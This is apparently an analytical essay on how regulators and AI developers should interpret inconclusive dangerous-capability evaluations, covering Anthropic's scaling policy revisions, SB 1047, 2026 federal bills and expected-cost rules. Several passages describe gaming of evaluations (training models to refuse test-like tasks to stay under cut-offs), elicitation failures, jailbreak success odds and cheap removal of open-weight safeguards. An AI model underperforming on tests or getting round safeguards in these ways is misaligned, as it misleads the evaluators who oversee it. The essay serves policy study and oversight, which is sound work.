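Another team tests the model that had 24 successes. If that team gets 41, the original team probably elicited too little, as some suspected. If it gets 22, there are no tests left, and the parties need a separate rule for acting without a clear answer.

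The protocol may be most useful for interpreting the score of the model that succeeded 4 times. The control model succeeded only 31 times when it should have succeeded about 60 times, which means something in the set-up was lowering both models' scores. Without the control, the model with 4 successes would look like the safest in the table, and its developer would probably present it that way.

### How Anthropic moved away from fixed tests

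The history of Anthropic's policy shows how hard it is to keep such criteria. The 2023 version set a pass mark for autonomous replication and specified how often to test, how much computation to use for elicitation, and how large a safety buffer to leave below the danger level.

A year later, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported that it had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy, left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and finished one round of testing three days late. In one area, it hadn't designed its tests to establish the required buffer. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. They are some evidence for specific rules, because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to test "adequately".

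Version 2, in October 2024, dropped the prespecified tests. Anthropic instead had to argue that each model was far enough below the thresholds. According to Anthropic's changelog, fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. One critic replied online that the "if" in the if-then commitment now depended on the personal judgement of two executives. The critic had also disliked the original version, because it let Anthropic decide after a test that the test had been too conservative.

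Version 2.2, from May 2025, still put the burden of proof on Anthropic. The company had to map the likely threats, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the capability, show that researchers with an attacker's resources couldn't get useful results, and forecast how much scores might rise before the next round of tests. It also had to check that low scores came from the model and not from the design of the test. If it couldn't show all this, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

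Version 2.2 also kept a simple way to rule out both of Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic needed to show only that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. This criterion was clear and easy to test, but it could reassure only while models were weak. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The same month, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the lower threshold, but that ruling out that threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

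Version 3 came out two weeks later. In the current version, 3.4, Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is low. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, and turned several other commitments into recommendations for the whole industry.

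In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused for safeguards while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons in its announcement of version 3: the political climate had turned against regulation, the safeguards for the higher levels would be very hard for one company to put in place, and preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

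The old rules may also have tempted Anthropic to misjudge its models. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that crossing one of the higher thresholds would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. The employee who led the rewrite of the rules has described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant skills, but didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions.

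These reasons are serious, but they don't show that stating criteria in advance is hopeless. Low scores on the quick biology tests could reassure Anthropic, but high scores couldn't establish danger, so the results were inconclusive once models did well. A protocol specifying which scores would reassure, establish danger or be inconclusive would have exposed this gap before the tests ran. The laboratory trial was a sensible follow-up, but a follow-up has to finish before the model it concerns is out of date. This is a reason to develop faster follow-up tests or start the slow ones earlier.

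### Who judges a strong argument

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks who decides whether an argument is strong. For Anthropic's models, that is presumably Anthropic, and Mowshowitz thinks a company can always convince itself that its argument is strong if the release matters enough to it. Even readers who trust Anthropic may not trust every other developer to judge its own case. Mowshowitz sympathises with the point that nobody yet knows what all the red lines should be, but thinks it's a bad sign if a company can't name any.

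Mowshowitz also considers the alternative of letting a government decide. The government would then have an arbitrary veto over every release, which it could use as leverage over the companies. Critics of discounting worry about the same abuse. He concludes that the requirements have to be more concrete until someone finds a process people can trust. Published cut-offs would help because they limit a government's discretion as much as a company's.

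Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, disliked version 3 at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to maintain a commitment it won't follow. They also welcome the Risk Reports, which Anthropic must now publish every three to six months with its reasons for going ahead. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that its policy requires an outside review only in narrow circumstances.

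Anthropic has shown that it can set a criterion in advance when the question is narrow enough. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reproduces a goal that the company set in February 2026, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. The goal was to develop an internal method for getting past Anthropic's own safeguards on chemical and biological weapons that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. In October the company reported success, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological safeguards from April to September. Anthropic did the comparison itself, and whether one set of findings is "more substantial in aggregate" than another is partly a matter of judgment. Still, the goal had a benchmark and a deadline, and Anthropic could have visibly missed it.

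Anthropic's threshold for AI research is much less clear. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, according to a document about the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The document is dated the day before the November filing in which Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But outsiders then need to know in advance which of the two assessments triggers the safeguards.

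### What companies explain and what they leave out

The main finding of the 2025 review of safety reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic was that the companies published scores and declared their models safe, but usually didn't explain how they reached that conclusion from the scores.

- OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and the company said that the fourth was close to its ceiling. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats, but didn't say why they weren't already past it.
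- Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't consistently help with the hardest stages of making a weapon. It published results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores to compare them with.
- Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its level of concern for biological weapons. It mentioned thresholds for many tests, but mostly didn't say what they meant or which tests had decided the matter.

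The reviewer thought that DeepMind's low hacking scores suggested a lack of dangerous skill, but complained that the company never said which scores would have changed its mind. The reviewer wrote that saying so "should be easy", unlike better elicitation, which costs money. A more cynical reader asked why companies would volunteer information that could only hurt them.

Since then, California, New York and the EU have started to require the largest developers to publish frameworks for assessing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly address the complaint by setting out the company's reasoning on each threat. But in March 2026, Williams and Freund found that no other leading AI company gave a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

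Anthropic now explains much more after a test than it did in 2025, but it commits to less beforehand. The commitment matters more to the unfalsifiability objection, because a company or regulator can write a good explanation for any decision it has already made, and readers can't tell whether a different score would have changed that decision.

### Problems with fixing criteria early

Criteria do go out of date. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. But Anthropic's argument is about deciding now how to test models that don't exist yet, so it doesn't apply to a test that the company will run next week on a model it has already trained. By then the evaluators know what the tasks are, how earlier models did and roughly how much elicitation might raise the scores. If they can't say which scores would reassure them, they probably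 don't know what the test is for.

Publishing criteria also encourages developers to aim for them. Developers usually train models to score higher on benchmarks, but on a test of dangerous skills they have a reason to keep the score just below the cut-off, perhaps by training the model to refuse anything that looks like the test. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing the type of task and the cut-offs but keeping the tasks themselves secret. If even the cut-offs are sensitive, they can publish a cryptographic hash of the document, a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed a word. When they release the document after the test, readers can recompute the hash to confirm that the document hasn't changed. A regulator should also look at scores across many models, because a long run of 11s and 12s with a cut-off of 12 would be suspicious.

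The hardest problem is that evaluators sometimes learn something important that they hadn't planned for. Suppose the model with 8 successes used a previously unseen type of attack in three of them. The score is still reassuring by the agreed rule, but ignoring the new attack would be foolish. In preregistered studies, researchers may report an unexpected finding, but they label it as unplanned and run a new study to test it. Evaluators can similarly order a separate test of the new attack, with its own cut-offs, and take temporary precautions if the danger seems urgent. They shouldn't relabel the 8 as a worrying score. A determined reader can find something odd in almost any set of transcripts, so allowing this would leave evaluators free to relabel a reassuring score after any test.

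### Telling a good revision from an excuse

People will sometimes have to change the criteria, so they need a way to tell a justified revision from the kind of ad hoc excuse that Popper warned about. They can ask whether they would have made the same change if the score had gone the other way. A regulator who lowers the cut-off from 12 to 7 after seeing a score of 8 almost certainly wouldn't have. Suppose instead that a new training method has raised the scores of five similar models by 15 points each. That is a good reason to replace the ten-point allowance, and it would be just as good if the model had scored 2 or 30. It also gives people a prediction to test, since they can apply the method to this model and see whether its score rises.

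A justified change should also apply to every agent. When the CORE-Bench team found that its marking rejected correct answers, the correction was fair only if it covered every agent. In general, a change should take effect from the next test. If it casts serious doubt on an old result, the evaluators should repeat that test rather than just announce a new verdict.

Anthropic's revision of July 2026 is a borderline case. The company's threshold for AI research referred to a doubling of progress, which readers could interpret in more than one way. The revision specified that the threshold isn't crossed if progress is steady and would merely have slowed down without AI's help. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend might well continue without speeding up, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of a rapid acceleration. The revision was probably an honest clarification, because Anthropic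 published it with a reason that didn't depend on any particular measurement, and four months later announced that it had met the revised threshold. A suspicious reader might still call it moving the goalposts, since it made the threshold harder to cross a month before a risk report in which the company put itself fairly close to it.

Popper held that a revision should make a claim easier to refute, and the larger changes, in versions 2 and 3, do worse by that standard. Anthropic had respectable reasons for both and explained them openly. But outsiders can only disagree with the company about what counts as a "strong argument", whereas they could compare a score with the pass mark it used for Claude 3 and tell the company it was wrong.

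## What may be done when a result stays inconclusive

A model's score may still be inconclusive after the last permitted test, and someone must then decide whether to release the model. Critics of discounting fear that an official will block it because the capability can't be ruled out. That would be a poor reason by itself, because it applies to every model, including those already on sale. The official also needs to consider how likely the model is to have the capability, how much harm the capability would do, and what would be lost by restricting the model.

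### Weighing the two errors

A regulator can make two mistakes here: releasing a dangerous model and restricting a harmless one. If a restriction would prevent all the harm, the regulator should impose it when

probability of the capability × harm > cost of restricting

"Harm" means the average harm expected if the model has the capability and the developer releases it without the restriction. The cost includes users' losses as well as the developer's lost revenue.

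Suppose the harm is 100 and the cost is 5, in the same units, so the cut-off is 5%. In the earlier example of a red team that failed to elicit a capability, the probability that the model had it anyway was 4.1% using the team's estimated detection rate, and 10.7% using a cautious lower bound on that rate. The first probability is below the cut-off, so the rule permits release, but the second is above it and supports restriction. Two regulators can therefore discount the same null result by different, defensible amounts and make opposite decisions.

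Another test might lead them to the same decision. If a second, independent team with a detection rate of 0.72 also fails, the cautious regulator's probability drops from 10.7% to 3.2%, below the cut-off. Ordering that test before deciding lowers the cautious regulator's expected loss from 5 to about 3.4, so the test is worthwhile if running it and waiting for the result add less than about 1.6 to the loss.

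Regulators also have milder options than blocking a model. Suppose a filter for dangerous requests costs 1 and prevents 60% of the harm. The table shows each option's cost plus the harm that would remain.

| Probability of the capability | Release freely | Release with the filter | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 5 |
| 4.1% | 4.1 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 10.7% | 10.7 | 5.3 | 5 |
| 30% | 30 | 13 | 5 |

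The filter is the cheapest option between about 1.7% and 10%, so the regulator who was right not to block the model at 4.1% should still ask for the filter.

### Who chooses the numbers

Near the cut-off, small changes to the inputs reverse the decision. Raising the starting probability from 30% to 35% increases the 4.1% to 5.1%, and raising the harm from 100 to 125 also pushes the expected harm above 5. A developer facing the 10.7% figure can avoid the restriction by claiming that the restriction would cost 11.

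An official can justify restricting every model by choosing a huge figure for harm. If the harm is 1,000,000 and the cost is still 5, the cut-off is 0.0005%. A test could lower the probability that a model is capable from 30% to below that cut-off only if it missed fewer than one in about 86,000 capable models. The official could therefore accept Bayes's theorem and every test result, and still restrict any model. The unfalsifiability objection is then correct again, though the fault is in the estimate of harm rather than the treatment of the evidence.

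Developers can also abuse the rule by counting only the harm they would have to pay for. If a company expects to pay for a tenth of the damage, it will count the harm as 10 instead of 100 and release the model at any probability below 50%.

It would help to fix the figures before the test and use the same ones for every comparable model. An official who set the harm at 100 for one company's model and 10,000 for its rival's would then have to explain the difference. The harm figure should also include only the harm this model adds. If people can already download an equally capable model, restricting this one prevents very little harm.

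The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, contains a rule much like this one. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The bill leaves this assessment to independent verification organisations rather than supplying the numbers itself. These organisations must submit their proposed benchmarks and methods to get a government licence, so their methods would at least be on record before they assessed a model.

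People disagree strongly about whom to trust with these judgements. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations argued that government must set binding safety standards because companies can't be trusted to set their own. But governments can misuse such power, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes Anthropic as a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". Both concerns seem reasonable, and they are a good reason to make whoever chooses the numbers publish them.

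### SB 1047 and the burden of proof

An inconclusive result counts against whoever bears the burden of proof. The model is restricted if its developer must show that it is safe, and released if the government must show that it is dangerous.

The burden of proof also affects how hard people look for a capability. A developer that has to show its agent lacks a capability has a reason to pay for a sensitive test, provided that the judge asks about the test's detection rate. If an inconclusive result is decided in the developer's favor, it has a reason to keep the test weak and limit outsiders' access.

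The required level of proof matters as much as who must supply it. If the government had to show that a model is more likely than not to be dangerous, it would have to permit release at a 49% probability of danger, accepting an expected harm of 49 to avoid a cost of 5. The government can bear the burden of proof under the expected-cost rule only if it has to prove something weaker, such as a probability of danger above 5%.

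California's SB 1047 put the burden on developers. The March 2024 version, described in California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (about ten times as many as any existing model had used) and models of similar ability. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by making a "positive safety determination", which required it to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

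Allowing for a safety margin and modifications after training, it also had to rule out that the model might come close to such a capability. A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model.

The developer had to consider this before training began, and certify any determination under penalty of perjury. If it couldn't make one, it could still train the model unless there was an unreasonable risk of serious harm, but it needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. After training, it had to test the model and could then make the determination. If it still couldn't, it could release the model with reasonable safeguards unless an unreasonable risk remained. A developer that made an honest mistake stayed within the law if it reported the mistake within 30 days of completing training and stopped running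 the model until it complied. Failing to rule out a capability therefore added duties but did not automatically result in a ban.

A later draft called this exception a "limited duty exemption" and required "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked the capability. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce, which called this a "perpetual catch-22". The Chamber argued that developers couldn't know what a model could do until they had trained it, and couldn't train it until they knew. The Chamber overlooked the option of training the model with safeguards and claiming the exemption afterwards.

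Other critics said that developers would have to prove that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, which researchers at Caltech called "virtually impossible". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) replies that the bill at the time required only reasonable assurance and specified that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

Brookings is right that the bill didn't require proof, but the critics could have made a better argument. The bill counted later modifications by outside experts without clearly limiting the experts' budget, methods or time. A developer might be reasonably confident about what three hackers could do in a month but have no idea what the best researchers in the world could do by 2030.

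In an online post, a supporter of the bill suggested counting only modifications that add less than 25% to the model's training computation and cost, and that use methods invented within two years. This would have made a developer's claim refutable. The same supporter said they would oppose the bill if officials successfully challenged exemptions for models, such as GPT-4, for which evaluators could rule out hazardous capabilities fairly well.

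In June 2024 the Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption. The committee reasoned that the bill treated all models above the computing threshold as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some entirely. Every developer of a covered model would then have to write a safety protocol and assess the risks. The supporter regretted this, because it made the bill more costly for developers of harmless models without improving safety.

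Industry had complained that the exemption was too hard to get, and as a result no test score, however low, could release a developer from the basic duties. Critics of discounting fear something close to this, but the duties were fairly modest, and test results still affected which safeguards were reasonable. The new text also required developers to identify in advance "specific tests" that would suffice for reasonable assurance.

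The legislature's final version of the bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks, instead of providing "reasonable assurance". At Anthropic's request, it also let the attorney general sue only after a critical harm had happened or become imminent. Brookings thought these changes probably made the bill less rigorous but legally more certain, because courts have applied the reasonable care standard for hundreds of years. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He vetoed it on 29 September 2024, so no court had to decide how much elicitation was reasonable.

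*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines the first year of SB 53, the transparency law that California passed instead. SB 53 makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't make them prove that a model is incapable. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern in other states, where the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

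### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each imposed safeguards on a model because they couldn't rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May under the protections its policy called ASL-3. The relevant threshold was whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain biological, chemical or similar weapons. Anthropic said it hadn't determined that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but that it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

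The evidence was worrying but inconclusive. In one small trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. A good plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out in a laboratory.

Anthropic added classifiers that screened conversations for weapons-related requests, and strengthened its security to make the model's weights harder to steal. An earlier version of the classifiers, tested on ordinary traffic, had raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. By early 2026, a newer version added about 1% to the computation. The classifiers also blocked some biologists' legitimate questions, although Anthropic could exempt approved users.

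OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as highly capable in biology as a precaution. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations with a topic classifier and a second model that judged the flagged ones, and suspended the accounts of users who broke the rules. The burden of these measures is harder to quantify, but it probably also fell mainly on biologists whose ordinary work resembled something dangerous.

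Later evidence hasn't settled whether either model could give that much help. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. With so few successes in either group, the trial had little chance of detecting even a fairly large benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In a later analysis, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.6.

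The trial gives some reason to doubt that models of that period turned novices into capable virologists, but it doesn't show that the companies were wrong to be cautious. The companies had to decide before the results existed, the possible harm was enormous, and they still released both models. Under the expected-cost rule, narrow safeguards that imposed little burden were reasonable even if the probability of harm was quite low.

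The weaker part of Anthropic's decision was that it set no date for deciding whether to keep the protections. It called them provisional and said it might remove them if further testing showed that Opus 4 hadn't crossed the threshold. Leaving the date open is tolerable when a company restricts its own product, but a regulator shouldn't have the same freedom.

### What the 2026 proposals would require people to prove

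Several American proposals would let the federal government stop a model. They differ mainly in what developers must show routinely and what officials must show in an emergency.

| Proposal | What developers must do or show | What the government needs to stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The largest must have a licensed outside body assess whether risks are acceptable | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk, which the Commerce Secretary must justify if challenged | Introduced in the House in July |
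| Senate draft | Show that they are taking reasonable precautions | Not settled, but companies could go to court | Talks stalled in September |
| Anthropic's draft | Undergo periodic outside evaluation | A court order, based on an imminent risk | Circulated privately, leaked in October |
| SAFE AI Act | Show that they have done their safety work, with outside checks | A "serious and immediate danger" | Outline published on 19 November, bill text to follow |

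The Senate draft is the vaguest. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the draft would create a duty of care and let the government block models it considered unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. Another Reuters story, Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), added that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. Reuters couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable".

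Stan (2026) pointed out in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators hadn't published any text. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the November election. President Trump had also suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI.

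Anthropic's draft bill puts the heaviest burden on the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Hashim says the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators.

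The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, users and the public. A critic Hashim quotes objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The requirement to show an imminent risk partly covers this, but the draft still addresses one side of the expected-cost rule, the harm of blocking, more explicitly than the other.

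Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and let developers pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Another critic predicts that the evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". If so, their detection rates would be low and their null results should be heavily discounted. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has agreed to revise the draft. The promised revision concerns how the draft would override state laws, and Hashim adds that the company suggested it would address some other complaints in later proposals.

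The SAFE AI Act is still only an outline. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises emergency powers and due process. Celeste Maloy, one of the sponsors, says companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. That standard is much easier to meet than proving that a model is incapable, though its difficulty will depend on the bill's text.

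An inconclusive test result wouldn't obviously be enough to stop a model under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft or the SAFE AI outline, because each requires something like an imminent danger. But the wording could be abused. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". Because these definitions don't specify how probable the harm has to be, an official could argue that a capability nobody has ruled out is already a present and material risk.

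Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a similar complaint about November proposals from Congress and California, which depend on someone being able to recognise an imminent catastrophe but don't specify what evidence would show one. A separate House bill seems even more open to this objection. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of systems "deemed capable" of catastrophic harm.

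Requiring imminence can also make officials act too late. They can suspend a hosted model on the day somebody demonstrates a dangerous skill, but they cannot recall an open-weight model that has already been released.

### Keeping a restriction within bounds

The FRONTIER Act has the most developed protections against arbitrary orders. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order, which would require a written finding, after 90. The Secretary would have to state the basis for every order and the conditions for lifting it, and lift it once the developer met them. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

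The conditions for lifting an order are the most direct answer to the unfalsifiability objection, because they require the official to say what would be reassuring. The expiry dates also mean that a restriction lapses unless the official makes a case for keeping it, so the developer doesn't have to keep proving its case to get the restriction removed.

These periods are long enough for useful work. A typical evaluation, which the EU puts at 20 business days, would fit inside a 45-day order. A laboratory trial lasting all summer would need longer, though it might fit inside a 90-day order.

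The rule for renewals requires a "fresh finding" but, at least as the summary describes it, not fresh evidence, so an official could renew by repeating the old doubts every 90 days. A better rule would allow renewal only if the official reported a new result or showed that the developer had obstructed the follow-up test.

Suppose a model has had two inconclusive scores, and the regulator puts the probability that it is dangerous at 8%. With the costs used above, the expected cost is 8 for free release, 5 for blocking and 4.2 for release with the filter. A useful order might then require the filter for 90 days, and end early if an independent red team with a detection rate of at least 0.9 fails to elicit the capability. That failure would lower the probability to 0.9%, where free release has the lowest expected cost.

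The developer can challenge any of these figures, for example by arguing that 8% is too high or pointing out that the regulator used a different figure for harm last month. It can't do either if the regulator writes in the order only that it "could not rule out" a risk.

An appeal has to be fast, because after a year there may be no demand for the company's model even if the company wins. It also needs judges who can tell a competent elicitation effort from a poor one. Judges who defer entirely to officials provide little protection, but if they ignore the evaluators' expertise, they may make worse decisions than the evaluators would.

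Expiry dates do little if the underlying standards can only get stricter. Under the proposal in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the regulator's standards would "never fall below a level already set". This would prevent a future government from weakening them under industry pressure, but it would also keep a safeguard after good evidence showed it was unnecessary. Herley describes unnecessary password rules piling up in this way.

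Other rules favour release by default. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework that would require a government evaluation before release, but let the developer go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. The deadline stops officials from delaying a model indefinitely, but a dangerous model could be released because the government had too few staff to evaluate it in time. A fairer rule might extend the deadline once and require basic safeguards in the meantime.

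### Relying on safeguards instead of inability

A developer can avoid much of this dispute by assuming that its model is dangerous and arguing that its safeguards are good enough. Suppose the model certainly has the capability, and releasing it without safeguards would do 100 units of harm. Safeguards that prevent 97% of that harm leave 3 units, and if using them causes a loss of 1 more, the total is 4. If blocking the model would lose more than 4 units, the developer can justify release without any null result about the capability.

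A single successful attack on the safeguards would refute this kind of argument. The developer can keep testing the argument after release by paying people who find ways around the safeguards and by studying how users try to misuse the model. When somebody finds a weakness, the developer can fix it without withdrawing the model.

But a red team's failure to break the safeguards is also a null result, so it still matters how often the team finds weaknesses that exist. Evaluators can estimate that rate by planting weaknesses in the safeguards.

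A high refusal rate can also give a false sense of security. Even at Astra's refusal rate of 91.5%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. A developer needs other measures, such as closing the attacker's account after the first few attempts. The developer also has to consider the drawbacks of excessive caution, as with Claude Fable 5's filters.

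Safeguards offer much less protection for open-weight models. Brookings reported in 2024 that determined people could remove safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer that wants to publish weights therefore depends mainly on showing that the model can't do much harm, which requires the null results that people find hardest to accept. It could first offer the model only on its own servers for several months while outside teams try to elicit dangerous skills from a version without safeguards. If those teams fail, it could then publish the weights.
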